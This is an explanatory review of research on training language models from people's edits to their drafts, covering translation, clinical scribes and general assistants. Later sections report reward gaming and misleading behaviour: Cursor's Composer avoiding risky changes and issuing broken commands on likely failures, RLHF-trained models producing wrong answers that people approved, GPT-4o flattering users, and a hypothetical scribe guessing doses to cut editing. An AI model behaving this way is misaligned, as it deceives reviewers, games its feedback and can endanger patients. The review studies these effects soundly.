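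In tests with GPT-4 as both writer and user, the best versions of CIPHER cut the average editing from about 241 tokens per summary to 165, and from 156 tokens per email to 42. When the writer had the true preferences from the start, the averages were 33 and 9. Context also mattered, since two simpler systems that inferred one preference for every type of document needed more editing on summaries than a system that learned nothing.

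Gao and colleagues also tested CIPHER with three human editors, who left 60% of its summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of the summaries written with the true preferences. The researchers had told the editors which preferences to apply, so the test measured whether the summaries followed the instructions more than whether people liked them.

A user can read and correct a written preference, and a company can delete it much more easily than it can remove what a trained model has learned. Using written preferences is also cheaper than training a separate model for every user. But the description can be wrong. For summaries of research papers, the simulated user preferred simple English in the style of a tweet, with emojis. CIPHER correctly inferred the emojis but also inferred a preference for bullet points, which the simulated user did not have.

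The approach is better suited to habits than to facts. If a doctor always turns bullet points into prose, one sentence describing that preference can improve all her later drafts. But if she changes "Continue tacrolimus" to "Stop tacrolimus", the obvious explanation is that this patient should stop the drug, and adding that to the instructions for another patient's note would be dangerous.

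## Have models trained on people's edits improved?

Misra and colleagues tested their methods on simulated editors. Models trained on real people's edits have usually improved on the measures researchers chose. Studies that isolate the effect of the edits have mostly relied on automatic scores, so it is hard to tell whether a reader would notice the difference. Those that asked people to judge the results have mostly changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the edits contributed.

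### Learning while the translator works

The main exceptions are early experiments in translation. In online adaptation, a translator corrects each sentence the system translates, and the system trains on the correction before translating the next one. *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017) tested this with 29 translation students, who corrected German translations of English patents. The system translated 2,209 sentences twice, once while learning from the corrections and once without, and a different student corrected each version.

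With learning from edits, the students made about 30 edits per 100 words, down from about 35. They also rated the machine's version of each sentence before editing it, and learning raised that rating by 6 points out of 100. The machine's output also moved closer to the official German patents, which the students could not look up, so the improvement didn't depend only on how much they chose to change.

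However, the students did not save a significant amount of time. They got faster from day to day, but much more through practice than through the system's learning. The test also favoured adaptation, because each session covered three to five similar patents and a term corrected once was likely to come up again. An AI scribe would probably learn less from a doctor's corrections if the next patient had a different complaint.

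*Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar study with experienced professionals. It also reports less editing and better translations, and the translators liked the system.

### Separating the post-edit from the draft

Berger and colleagues instead trained Tower-Base, an open multilingual language model, on a fixed collection of post-edits. Other systems had translated 7,000 English segments from Wikipedia into German and 9,290 from Microsoft's software into Russian, and people had then corrected the translations. The researchers measured how often the model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the machine's draft, and used XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that scores translations, to rate the model's translations of new sentences.

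| Training | Post-edit more probable, German | Post-edit more probable, Russian | Quality score, German | Quality score, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.5% | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT | 61.7% | 57.2% | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| SFT, then preference training | 69.3% | 68.4% | 97.6 | 94.8 |

SFT made both the post-edits and the drafts more probable, even though it did not train the model on the drafts. This is probably because a draft and its post-edit share most of their words, so a model that learns to write one also becomes more likely to write the other. In Russian, the drafts' probability rose more than the post-edits' did. Preference training made the two probabilities diverge. In German, it left the post-edits more probable than before any training, while the drafts stayed at or below their original level.

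Most of the jump in the Russian quality score came from learning the task at all, since the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text. Preference training added 0.6 points in German and 1.2 in Russian (the difference between the last two rows), and both gains are statistically significant.

The final model scored higher than the human post-edits, which got 97.0 and 93.8. It may have translated better than the post-editors, or it may have learned to write text that the scoring network rates highly. Berger and colleagues used a smaller version of the same network to decide when to stop training, which makes the second explanation more plausible. The model's scores from a separate network, MetricX, also improved, but no human rater compared the translations.

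Whether models appear to improve depends heavily on the score used. In early trials, preference training lowered the scores that count shared words, but Berger and colleagues saw no difference in quality.

### SALT: training on each word of a clinical note

The scribe company Abridge has trained models on corrections that its users made in their ordinary work. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) introduced sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT), which lines up the draft with the final text and sorts the words into those the editor kept, added or deleted. In the paper's example, the editor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin".

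| Words | What the editor did | Loss for each word |
|---|---|---|
| patient, aspirin | Kept | −log p |
| doesn't, want, to, take | Added | −log p |
| takes, one, daily | Deleted | −log(1 − p) |

Here p is the probability the model gives to a word, given the words before it. The loss falls as kept and added words become more probable and deleted words become less probable. Suppose that after "patient" the model gives the deleted word "takes" a probability of 0.8 and the added word "doesn't" a probability of 0.05. The losses are 1.61 and 3.00. If training changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.5, the losses fall to 0.11 and 0.69.

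SALT penalizes "takes" directly, which SFT does not. It also scores the draft word by word, unlike DPO, so it rewards the model for "aspirin", which the editor kept.

SALT doesn't distinguish between an editor's reasons for deleting a word. If a doctor cuts a true sentence to shorten the note, the method treats every word of it as a mistake. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate corrections from personal preferences, and Jeong and colleagues warn against the assumption that every clinician's edit is a good training target.

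The training data came from 70 notes by seven physicians, which the researchers split into 1,279 short summaries. Doctors and human scribes had edited the notes without instructions from the researchers. The model, T5-small, had already been trained to summarize visits on an older set of human-written notes. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a model's summary shares with a reference text.

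| Further training | Compared with edited notes | Compared with older notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | No fair comparison | 36.07 |
| SFT on edited notes | 57.77 | 34.27 |
| SALT on edited notes | 58.39 | 34.79 |
| SFT on edited and older notes | 59.57 | 35.55 |
| SALT on edited and older notes | 60.43 | 36.26 |

(The first row has no score for edited notes because the editors had started from that model's own drafts.)

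SALT beat SFT by 0.6 points on the edited notes, but the margins of error overlap. Mixing older notes into SFT raised the score by 1.8 points. Training on the edits alone made the model worse at matching the older notes, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. Only the combination in the last row fully recovered the original score.

ROUGE is an especially weak measure of progress for edited notes. About 94% of the words in these final texts came from the draft, so a model can score well by writing as T5-small did, whether or not it avoids the mistakes that doctors corrected. When Yao and colleagues trained a larger model, T5-large, on the same notes with SFT, its score rose from 40.5 to 64.3, although nobody had edited its drafts. The overlap between drafts and final texts probably explains much of that rise. SALT scored slightly lower than SFT, at 63.5.

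Yao and colleagues saw this weakness and also counted the editors' changes directly. When trained with SALT rather than SFT, the small model used 5% fewer of the words editors had deleted. It also used 7% fewer of the words they had added, though SALT is meant to make it use more. The result was better for medical concepts, such as drugs and diagnoses, where the model used 1% fewer of the deleted ones and 7% more of the added ones.

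They also compared SALT with DPO on GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. SALT scored 39.4 on ROUGE-1, SFT scored 38.1 and the better of two DPO versions scored 37.9. Yao and colleagues attribute DPO's lower score to its penalizing the whole draft when most of the words were fine. That criticism is reasonable, but the test may have been unfair to DPO. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap, which fell in Berger's early trials without any visible loss of quality. The test also left out SFT followed by preference training, the order that worked best for translation.

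The human evidence for SALT is limited. Two medical students compared summaries of 25 conversation excerpts and ranked the version in the table's last row highest, as GPT-4 did on a larger sample. For privacy reasons, the excerpts came from the older data, so no person judged whether the model had improved on the kind of notes that doctors had edited.

### Physicians' ratings of a trained model

Another clinical project did ask physicians. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) adapted Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to write notes from doctor-patient conversations. Three physicians read three drafts of each note, picked the best and the worst, and corrected the best one where needed. The researchers then trained the model with DPO and repeated the process once.

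Four other physicians rated notes on 40 conversations without knowing who or what had written them. They found the model's notes acceptable or better in 92.8% of ratings. Its assessments and plans scored 4.2 out of 5 for readiness for use, the same as those written by physicians.

These ratings show that the finished model wrote usable notes, but not that the edits made it better. Before the physicians gave feedback, the model had already trained on hospital discharge summaries and on notes by Google's Gemini, and nobody rated its notes blind at that stage. Two of the three physicians who gave the feedback noticed fewer invented details after the first round of DPO, but they knew which notes came later. Even if they were right, the model may have improved more because the physicians chose the best draft than because they corrected it.

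A clinical study that isolated the effect of the edits and used blind ratings would need real drafts paired with their edited versions, which are hard to share because they contain patients' information. In 2026, Jeong and colleagues examined 30,000 edited notes from a commercial scribe to learn how clinicians edit, then trained their models on partly simulated edits because no real ones from such products were public.

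### Edits in general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models can avoid this problem by paying people to edit. For Llama 3, annotators compared two answers to the same prompt and sometimes edited the better one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta ranked the edited answer first, the original version of it second and the rejected answer last, then trained a reward model on these rankings. Meta used the reward model to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 new answers to each prompt, and trained Llama on the selected answers. An edit could therefore influence Llama even if Llama never trained on the edited text.

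Annotators could produce an "edited" answer by rewriting it themselves or by telling the model what to fix. Meta's account shows that a large developer thought edits worth collecting, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of the ordinary choices, so it doesn't show how much the edits helped.

NVIDIA used edits to train a model that revises answers instead of one that writes them. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one group of annotators commented on answers from various models, and another group edited the answers to address the comments. NVIDIA trained a feedback model on the comments and an editing model on 14,461 edited answers. In the system, one model answers a request, the feedback model criticizes the answer, and the editing model revises it.

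On Arena Hard, an automatically scored benchmark of difficult requests, the system raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger NVIDIA model improved only from 85.0 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. When that model did its own editing in response to the trained model's feedback, it scored 85.4. The human edits may therefore account for most of the two-point gain, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

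NVIDIA then had the system produce many answers and comments for each request and select the best result, which brought the score to 92.7. Annotators compared this full version with the original model on 44 usable prompts. They preferred the new answer in 16 cases and the old one in seven, and saw little difference in 21. If neither were better, a split at least as uneven as 16 to seven would occur about 9% of the time. The comparison also tested the whole system, including the extra answers and the selection, so it is weak evidence of whether the edits helped.

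After supervised fine-tuning on human edits, NVIDIA's editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. Human editors keep most of a draft, so a model can get most of the words right by copying it. NVIDIA solved this with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that scored good edits above unchanged answers.

The reward model also learned to reject bad edits, in which annotators had ignored the comments and followed their own opinions. Those edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them slightly. The researchers suspect that some annotators cut text because deleting is easier than writing.

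### The cost of an edit compared with other feedback

A developer who pays for edits could instead pay for simpler feedback. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked ten people, mostly translation students, to correct some machine translations of TED talks and only mark the wrong words in others. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it.

A correction contains more information than a mark, which shows where an error is but not what should replace it. The participants also had no way to mark a missing word or a wrong word order. The researchers still improved a translation system with either kind of data, so a developer on a fixed budget might do better with five marked sentences than with one corrected sentence.

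Kreutzer and colleagues found that people agreed more about corrections than about marks. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for marks. But they compared only the share of words that people changed or marked in each sentence, so two people could agree perfectly on this measure and still write different corrections.

The participants also tended to over-edit. They left 26% of sentences unmarked when marking, but fewer than 1% unchanged when correcting, and some of their corrections replaced wording that was already accurate and fluent. They missed errors too. One translation gave the name of the program cadnano as "Caboano", and the correction kept the wrong name.

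Berger and colleagues cite a 2018 study which found that people agreed more when they rated translations on a five-point scale than when they chose between two, and that training on the ratings produced better translations. Kreutzer and colleagues did not test ratings or pairwise choices, and the 2018 study did not compare either with edits, so the two studies don't show which of the three gives the most benefit for its cost.

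The price of an edit matters less to a hospital or a translation agency, because somebody has to correct the draft anyway. People who edit for a living may also make fewer needless changes. The post-editors of Berger's Russian segments left more than half of them unchanged, although those drafts may have needed less work than the TED talks.

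## Which edits teach a model the wrong thing?

An accurate and necessary edit can do more harm than a needless one if the reviewer relied on information the model never had. A needless edit mostly wastes training data.

Suppose a patient's blood results arrive after the visit, and the doctor adds "Potassium 5.6, repeat on Friday" to the scribe's draft. The final text is correct and more useful than the draft. But the scribe works from the conversation, in which nobody mentioned potassium. If the vendor trains its next model on this note, the model can't learn where the 5.6 came from, only that notes about similar patients tend to include a potassium result.

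If doctors add such a result to 60 out of 100 similar notes, SFT moves the model towards writing a potassium sentence about 60% of the time. The model may write one every time, with a typical number filled in, if the vendor has set it to always choose the most probable next word. The next doctor then receives a draft with a plausible result for a test that her patient may never have had. Preference training has the same problem, since it would teach the model to prefer notes with a potassium result.

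Jeong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins and the scribe company Abridge, call this an ungrounded edit, meaning a change to clinical content that the model's input doesn't support. They estimate that more than 45% of the 30,000 edited notes they examined contain at least one. A language-model tagger flagged 57% of the notes. One of the researchers checked 20 by hand and confirmed 80% of the flags, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%. With so few checks, the true figure could easily be a third or a half. It could also be higher, because they don't report checking the notes the tagger didn't flag. The estimate covers only the assessment and plan, where doctors probably draw most on what they know from elsewhere.

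### Three questions about an edit

Jeong and colleagues separate clinical edits from stylistic ones. They also ask whether the model's input supports a clinical change, and whether most clinicians would make the same edit or it reflects one person's preference. They then test two filters. One reverts edits that the input doesn't support, and a stricter one also reverts edits that reflect personal preference.

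| Edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | General or personal? | Filter for ungrounded edits | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue tacrolimus" becomes "Stop tacrolimus", as the doctor said aloud | Yes | Yes | General | Keeps | Keeps |
| The doctor adds a potassium result that arrived later | Yes | No | General | Reverts | Reverts |
| The doctor adds a minor detail from the visit that most colleagues would omit | Yes | Yes | Personal | Keeps | Reverts |
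| The doctor turns bullet points into prose | No | Not applicable | Personal | Keeps | Reverts |

Personal edits are less dangerous than ungrounded ones because they don't lead a model to put false results in notes. But a model trained on one doctor's habits will apply them to her colleagues' notes, and a model trained on many doctors' habits will get contradictory examples of when to use bullet points.

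To revert an edit, the software deletes what the reviewer added, restores what she deleted, or replaces her wording with the draft's. A language model then repairs any broken sentences. The other edits stay, so a note with six good corrections and one ungrounded addition still contributes the six corrections.

The developer therefore trains on a text that nobody wrote or approved. This is harmless when the filter removes the potassium result, but it can introduce errors when the reviewer replaced something. Suppose the draft contained an invented dose of 500 mg, and the doctor corrected it to 1,000 mg from the patient's chart. If the chart wasn't part of the scribe's input, the correction is ungrounded, and reverting it puts the invented dose back into the training data. A developer could avoid this by leaving such passages out of training.

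### Testing the filter

Jeong and colleagues built their partly simulated edits from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. The task was to summarize a patient's hospital stay from the earlier notes. Three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) wrote the drafts. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of a clinician's summary of the same stay. The facts it added therefore came from the clinician's summary, including some that were not in the earlier notes.

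The researchers used SFT to train each model on the edited versions of its own drafts. The table shows how much the medical concepts in the new summaries overlapped with those in clinicians' summaries (on a scale from 0 to 1), and what share of the new summaries' claims the earlier notes supported.

| Training | Gemma: overlap | Gemma: claims supported | Qwen: overlap | Qwen: claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
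| None | 0.230 | 86.4% | 0.253 | 90.0% |
| All edits | 0.359 | 79.9% | 0.380 | 75.3% |
| Ungrounded edits reverted | 0.355 | 87.6% | 0.371 | 88.0% |

Training on all the edits made the summaries overlap more with clinicians' summaries but left them less supported by the patients' records. The pattern was the same for Llama. A developer who measured only overlap would have called this a success. Training with the ungrounded edits reverted kept nearly all of the gain in overlap and recovered most or all of the lost support.

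Jeong and colleagues also tried reverting a random 30%, 50% or 75% of Qwen's ungrounded edits. The share of supported claims rose from 75% to 78%, 81% and 83% respectively, while the overlap hardly changed. The ungrounded edits had evidently contributed very little to the improvement. A filter that misses some of them should therefore still help, though a real filter's misses won't be random as they were here.

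The percentages don't account for length. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training and 220 after training on the filtered edits. If the number of claims grows with length, a 220-word summary with 12% of its claims unsupported contains more than twice as many unsupported claims as a 109-word summary with 10%. A doctor would have more to check, though each claim would be about as reliable as before.

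Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays, with three judging each pair. In eight of the ten, they found the untrained model's summary better grounded than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on filtered edits did better than the untrained model in three cases, equally well in six and worse in one. Ten cases are too few to establish how large the difference is, but its direction agrees with the automatic scores.

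With the stricter filter, the trained model was better in five cases, equal in one and worse in four. The automatic scores were also mixed. For Qwen and Llama, this filter produced the best-supported summaries but smaller gains in overlap, so some of the edits it removed as personal were probably useful.

### How far to trust the filter

The tagger often disagreed with experts. It matched clinicians' judgments of whether the earlier notes supported an edit for 78% of 150 edits to Gemma's drafts, 80% for Qwen's and 75% for Llama's. It matched the nurse practitioners' judgments of whether an edit was general or personal in 13 of 25 cases (52%), about what a coin toss would achieve. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on only 16 of those 25, so the distinction may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently. A developer who wants to remove personal edits would do better to compare what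 different doctors do with similar drafts.

The choice of tagger also matters. When Jeong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.5 for tagging and filtering, the share of Qwen's claims that were supported recovered to 83.5%, compared with 88.0% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had also simulated the edits, which may have made them easier for it to detect.

The simulated edits are a larger worry, because they changed the drafts much more than most real edits do. GPT-5.5 made about 25 edits to each of Llama's summaries, and the tagger classed about seven of those as ungrounded. Fewer than half of the real notes were estimated to contain even one ungrounded edit. GPT-5.5 nearly tripled the length of Qwen's drafts, a much bigger change than doctors typically made in the Davis pilot. Training on real edits would therefore probably lead to less invention than the table suggests. Some edits may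 also have been better grounded than they looked, since MIMIC-III may lack notes that the clinicians had read.

Filtering also requires the vendor to keep the transcript or other input for as long as it might want to train on the edits, because the tagger has to compare every edit with everything the model saw. Giving the scribe the missing information is a better remedy for some ungrounded edits. If the scribe could read the laboratory results, the doctor's potassium edit would become a grounded correction and a good training example.

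### The draft nobody changed

Filtering edits can't catch an error that the reviewer left in place, because there is no edit to examine. If a draft is unedited, she may have read it and found it correct, read it and missed a mistake, or never read it.

If ten of 100 drafts contain a serious error and reviewers fix six of them, the other four enter the training data as correct text. If the reviewers change nothing else, the developer has 94 unedited drafts, 90 right and four wrong, and can't tell from the edit pairs which are which.

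The effect depends on the training method. SFT on the final texts may still improve the model, since four of its 100 targets contain a serious error, compared with ten of the original drafts. DPO can't use unedited drafts, so a model trained with it learns nothing from those four. A model trained to predict the amount of editing is affected most, because it learns that the four faulty drafts needed no editing, just like the 90 good ones. If reviewers also restyle some of the good drafts, the model will learn to rate those as worse than the faulty ones.

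The four missed errors are also unlikely to be a random selection of the ten. Suppose five of the errors were wrong doses and five were omissions, and reviewers fixed every dose but only one omission, leaving four omissions in the final texts. A model that learned to reproduce those texts perfectly would make fewer errors than before, but all of them would be the kind that reviewers miss, and further rounds of training could make this worse.

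Some evidence suggests that mistakes concentrated in hard cases damage training more than scattered ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on preference pairs after swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on 30% of them. Swapping the pairs with the clearest preferences left most of the signal intact, while swapping the closest calls nearly destroyed it. In one model, swapping the clearest pairs reversed 23% of its preferences, and swapping the closest reversed 40%. A missed error is not the same as a swapped label, and a close call for a reward model may be easy for a doctor. Still, developers are probably too optimistic if they assume that reviewers' mistakes will average out.

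### When fewer edits become the goal

The problem gets worse if the developer rewards the model for drafts that need little editing, as in the cost-based method that Misra and colleagues analyse. Suppose the recording is unclear about a dose. The scribe can leave a marked gap, which the doctor always fills in, at a cost of one edit. Or it can write the most likely dose. If that guess is right 70% of the time, and doctors catch half of the wrong guesses, its average cost is

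0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 edits

Training to reduce editing would favour guessing the dose over leaving a gap, although guessing leaves a wrong dose in 15% of final notes and a gap leaves none. Guessing scores even better when doctors check less carefully. If they caught only one wrong guess in five, guessing would lead to only 0.06 edits per note, but 24% of final notes would contain a wrong dose.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar problem with a commercial coding tool in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company Cursor trains its model Composer on users' reactions. Part of the reward came from the changes Composer made to users' code, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky changes. It changed code less and less often until the developers noticed and adjusted the reward. A scribe trained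 this way might leave out difficult parts of the conversation, since doctors often don't notice omissions.

Cursor had also been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because those failures didn't count against it. A scribe vendor could make the same mistake by discarding rejected drafts because there is no final text to compare them with, which would leave the worst drafts unpenalized.

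Jackson and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about this kind of training. In a live comparison, users kept the newly trained model's changes 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. They argue that real users are hard to fool, so each attempt to exploit the reward exposes a flaw in it. Their argument seems more plausible for code than for clinical notes. Faulty code often fails when someone runs it, but a wrong dose in a note may go unnoticed until it harms a patient, or even afterward.

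*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to detect. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. People then judged the results in 3 to 10 minutes each. They approved more of the models' answers after the training than before, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 30% to 48%, and the share of wrong story answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and often passed the few simple tests that people tried while failing more thorough ones.

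Later work has cast serious doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the software and found that it had cut the stories short. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading effect disappeared. They repeated only one of the three experiments, without the human judges. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and question only whether Wen's experiments show how strong that incentive is.

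Their criticism also helps in judging edits. The reward model in the original experiment could only favour answers that sounded right, because it had nothing to check them against. A doctor reviewing a scribe's note can check it against her memory of the visit. But that memory fades through the day, and by evening she may also be judging mainly whether the note sounds right.

The incentive has affected at least one widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept this behaviour in check, though several other changes may also have contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*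 (2026) cites wider evidence that some forms of sycophancy grow stronger after training on human preferences. Edits are much more detailed than thumbs-up ratings, but they also record what a person was willing to accept.

### Asking for reasons, auditing and weighting

The most direct way to find out what an edit means is to ask the person who made it. A scribe could offer three buttons, one each for a mistake in the draft, new information and style. But if a doctor makes five edits to each of 20 notes a day and spends five seconds on each answer, the answers take more than eight minutes a day, about half the time a scribe saved per eight scheduled hours in Rotenstein's study. Asking only about edits that the tagger has flagged as ungrounded would take less time.

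If answering is optional, a few people will supply most of the answers. Dai and colleagues found that one doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments in their data. Another group of 67 comments, about sleep medicine, seemed to reflect one specialist's enthusiasm for giving feedback more than any particular weakness of the scribe. A model trained on voluntary explanations would learn mainly from people like these, unless the developer limited how much each person could contribute.

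People's explanations can also be wrong. In an experiment by Wu, 50 people recruited online chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. Many praised details of an answer they had just turned down. A doctor who has just corrected her own patient's note should know her reasons much better than these participants did, but her explanation will be less reliable if the vendor asks a week later.

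None of this helps with drafts that nobody edited, so somebody has to audit a random sample of those against the recording or other source. In the example above, four of the 94 unedited drafts were wrong, or 4.3%. An audit of 500 such drafts would find about 21 errors, which would put the rate roughly between 2.5% and 6%. At ten minutes per draft, the audit would take 83 hours of skilled work, and the auditors would still miss some errors. But the errors they found would be especially valuable for training because ordinary editing never corrects them.

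Developers can't rely on routine measurements to reveal when edits teach a model the wrong thing. When Wu swapped 10% of preference labels at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to alarm most developers. OpenAI's automatic tests and user trials of its GPT-4o update looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. An audit is therefore useful only if the people who run it can stop or delay a release.

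A developer could also give more weight to careful reviewers. If ten of 100 drafts contain a serious error and a reviewer fixes nine of them, only one of her 91 unedited drafts is wrong (1.1%). If another reviewer signs everything unread, ten of his 100 are wrong, so the developer learns nothing from his approval. Her approval is much better evidence that a draft is correct.

The developer could measure how carefully reviewers check drafts by planting errors in them, as Biro and colleagues did. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a similar test in which experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. The developer would need both rates, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

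However, scoring one reviewer reliably requires many planted errors. If a doctor catches six out of ten, her true rate could be from about 30 to 80%. In a real clinic, the software would also have to remove any planted errors she missed before saving the note to the patient's record. The developer would have to keep those drafts out of the training data.

Weighting reviewers by how much they edit would favour people who like to rewrite, though it would be easier. The amount of editing also may not show what a reviewer noticed. The experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings in 21% of cases when the AI's assessment contained a planted error and in 17% when it was correct, so they often recognized a mistake without changing anything.

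## What happens when edited drafts accumulate and later models train on them?

Developers can replace a model much faster than reviewers can correct enough of its drafts to train another. So a developer may have to improve its latest model using only corrections of an older model's drafts. If reviewers then edit the new model's drafts and those edits train the next model, a mistake that reviewers miss can pass from model to model.

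### Stale edits in translation

Translation companies have collected edits the longest, so they already have this problem. Amazon had tens of thousands of post-edits of its older translation systems' output and wanted to use them to improve translations by GPT-OSS 120B, a newer language model. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty with stale edits, which are corrections of an older system's output used to train a newer and better model.

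Across 24,220 post-edited Hindi segments, the average edit rate was 0.426 against the older system's output and 0.517 against GPT-OSS's translations of the same English. About 55% of the post-edits were closer to the older system's version, 24% were closer to GPT-OSS's, and the rest were equally far from both.

These figures show only that the post-editors kept much of the old drafts' wording, since a post-edit can be close to a draft and still be excellent. Dhaipule and colleagues also argue that post-edits are typically worse than the new model's translations in most respects and better in a few, such as following the company's style guide. Their evidence is indirect, but it fits their finding that training GPT-OSS to imitate the post-edits barely improved its translations overall.

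DPO doesn't solve the problem, because it may make the post-edit more probable even when the new model already writes something better. StalePO, their alternative, lowers the probability of both the old draft and the post-edit, but lowers the draft's more. If r and r′ are the DPO scores of the draft and the final text, this part of the method minimizes

σ(r′) − σ(r′ − r)

In the earlier DPO example, model A made the final text more likely and model B made both texts less likely, yet DPO gave them the same loss. This formula gives model A −0.02 and model B −0.10, so training favours model B.

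As with model B, the lost probability could go to worse texts. The second part of StalePO therefore increases the loss if the model becomes less likely to write a translation that GPT-OSS wrote before training. The third part limits how far the model's probabilities for each next word can move from their starting values.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran seven automatic checks, covering legality, formatting, terminology, local conventions, style, accuracy and fluency. The table shows changes from the untrained model on 5,000 Hindi segments, in percentage points. The last column uses BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference, here the post-edit.

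| Training | Passed all seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | Overlap with post-edits (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +8.4 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| StalePO without the word-by-word limit | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +3.6 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | −1.0 |

In Turkish, StalePO raised the share of segments that passed every check by 4.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 0.2. Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments, but none of the Turkish ones, and found a gain of 13.8 points, close to the automatic result. Amazon doesn't disclose the pass rates themselves, so a gain of 14.9 points could mean a rise from 30% to 45% or from 80% to 95%.

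The choice of edits may partly explain the smaller gain in Turkish. For Hindi, the researchers kept only edits that made the style more conversational or fixed punctuation, where the old corrections were most likely to improve on the new model's output. For Turkish, they used all the edits. StalePO can't help if the new model's output is already better than the post-edits in every respect, and Dhaipule and colleagues advise against using it if the post-edits are better in every respect.

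Accuracy fell mostly because of minor cases of words left untranslated. A software company may accept that in exchange for better style, but a scribe vendor should not accept a similar trade, because a note that gets facts wrong more often is worse even if it reads better.

### Old edits as the reference answer

The last column of the table points to another problem with old edits. Developers often test a new model by comparing its output with texts that people have approved. On that test, SFT did best of the four methods and StalePO did worst, the reverse of their order on style.

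The test favours SFT because the reference translations began as the older system's drafts. That system used a formal Hindi word for "enter", and post-editors kept it. Amazon's style guide now asks for the English word in Hindi script. A model that follows the guide loses points for each such word, while a model that has learned to imitate the post-edits gains them. (BLEU was less harsh on the version of StalePO without the word-by-word limit, but three other reference-based scores rated it below the untrained model.)

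The same could happen with medical notes. If a vendor tests a new scribe against notes that doctors made by editing the old scribe's drafts, the new scribe will lose points for leaving out phrases the doctors only tolerated. If the old scribe wrongly wrote "Continue tacrolimus" and the doctor missed the error, a new scribe that correctly writes "Stop tacrolimus" could also lose points because it differs from the reference note. A vendor can avoid this by checking the new drafts against recordings of the visits, much as Dhaipule's team judged translations without using the post-edits.

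### How a missed error spreads through a medical record

An error in a signed note can do harm long before anyone trains a model on it. Lee traced a path an error could take from the scribe's note to the patient's problem list, then to a disease registry and the hospital's analytics. If "Continue tacrolimus" stayed in the signed note by mistake, the next doctor might copy it into a medication list, and a registry might count the patient as tolerating the drug. A doctor who later discovers the mistake will probably correct the current list but has little reason to reopen the old note. The vendor's edit pair would then still contain the error as text a doctor had approved.

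Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, give the example of an AI scribe that leaves out a patient's shortness of breath, so the next clinician may not know the patient mentioned it. They call for researchers to follow errors from the visit through later notes, referrals and AI summaries, and find out whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care. The article has no figures for how often errors spread.

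Doctors were spreading errors by copying text between notes long before AI scribes arrived. According to the American Medical Association, researchers at Penn Medicine analysed more than 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020.

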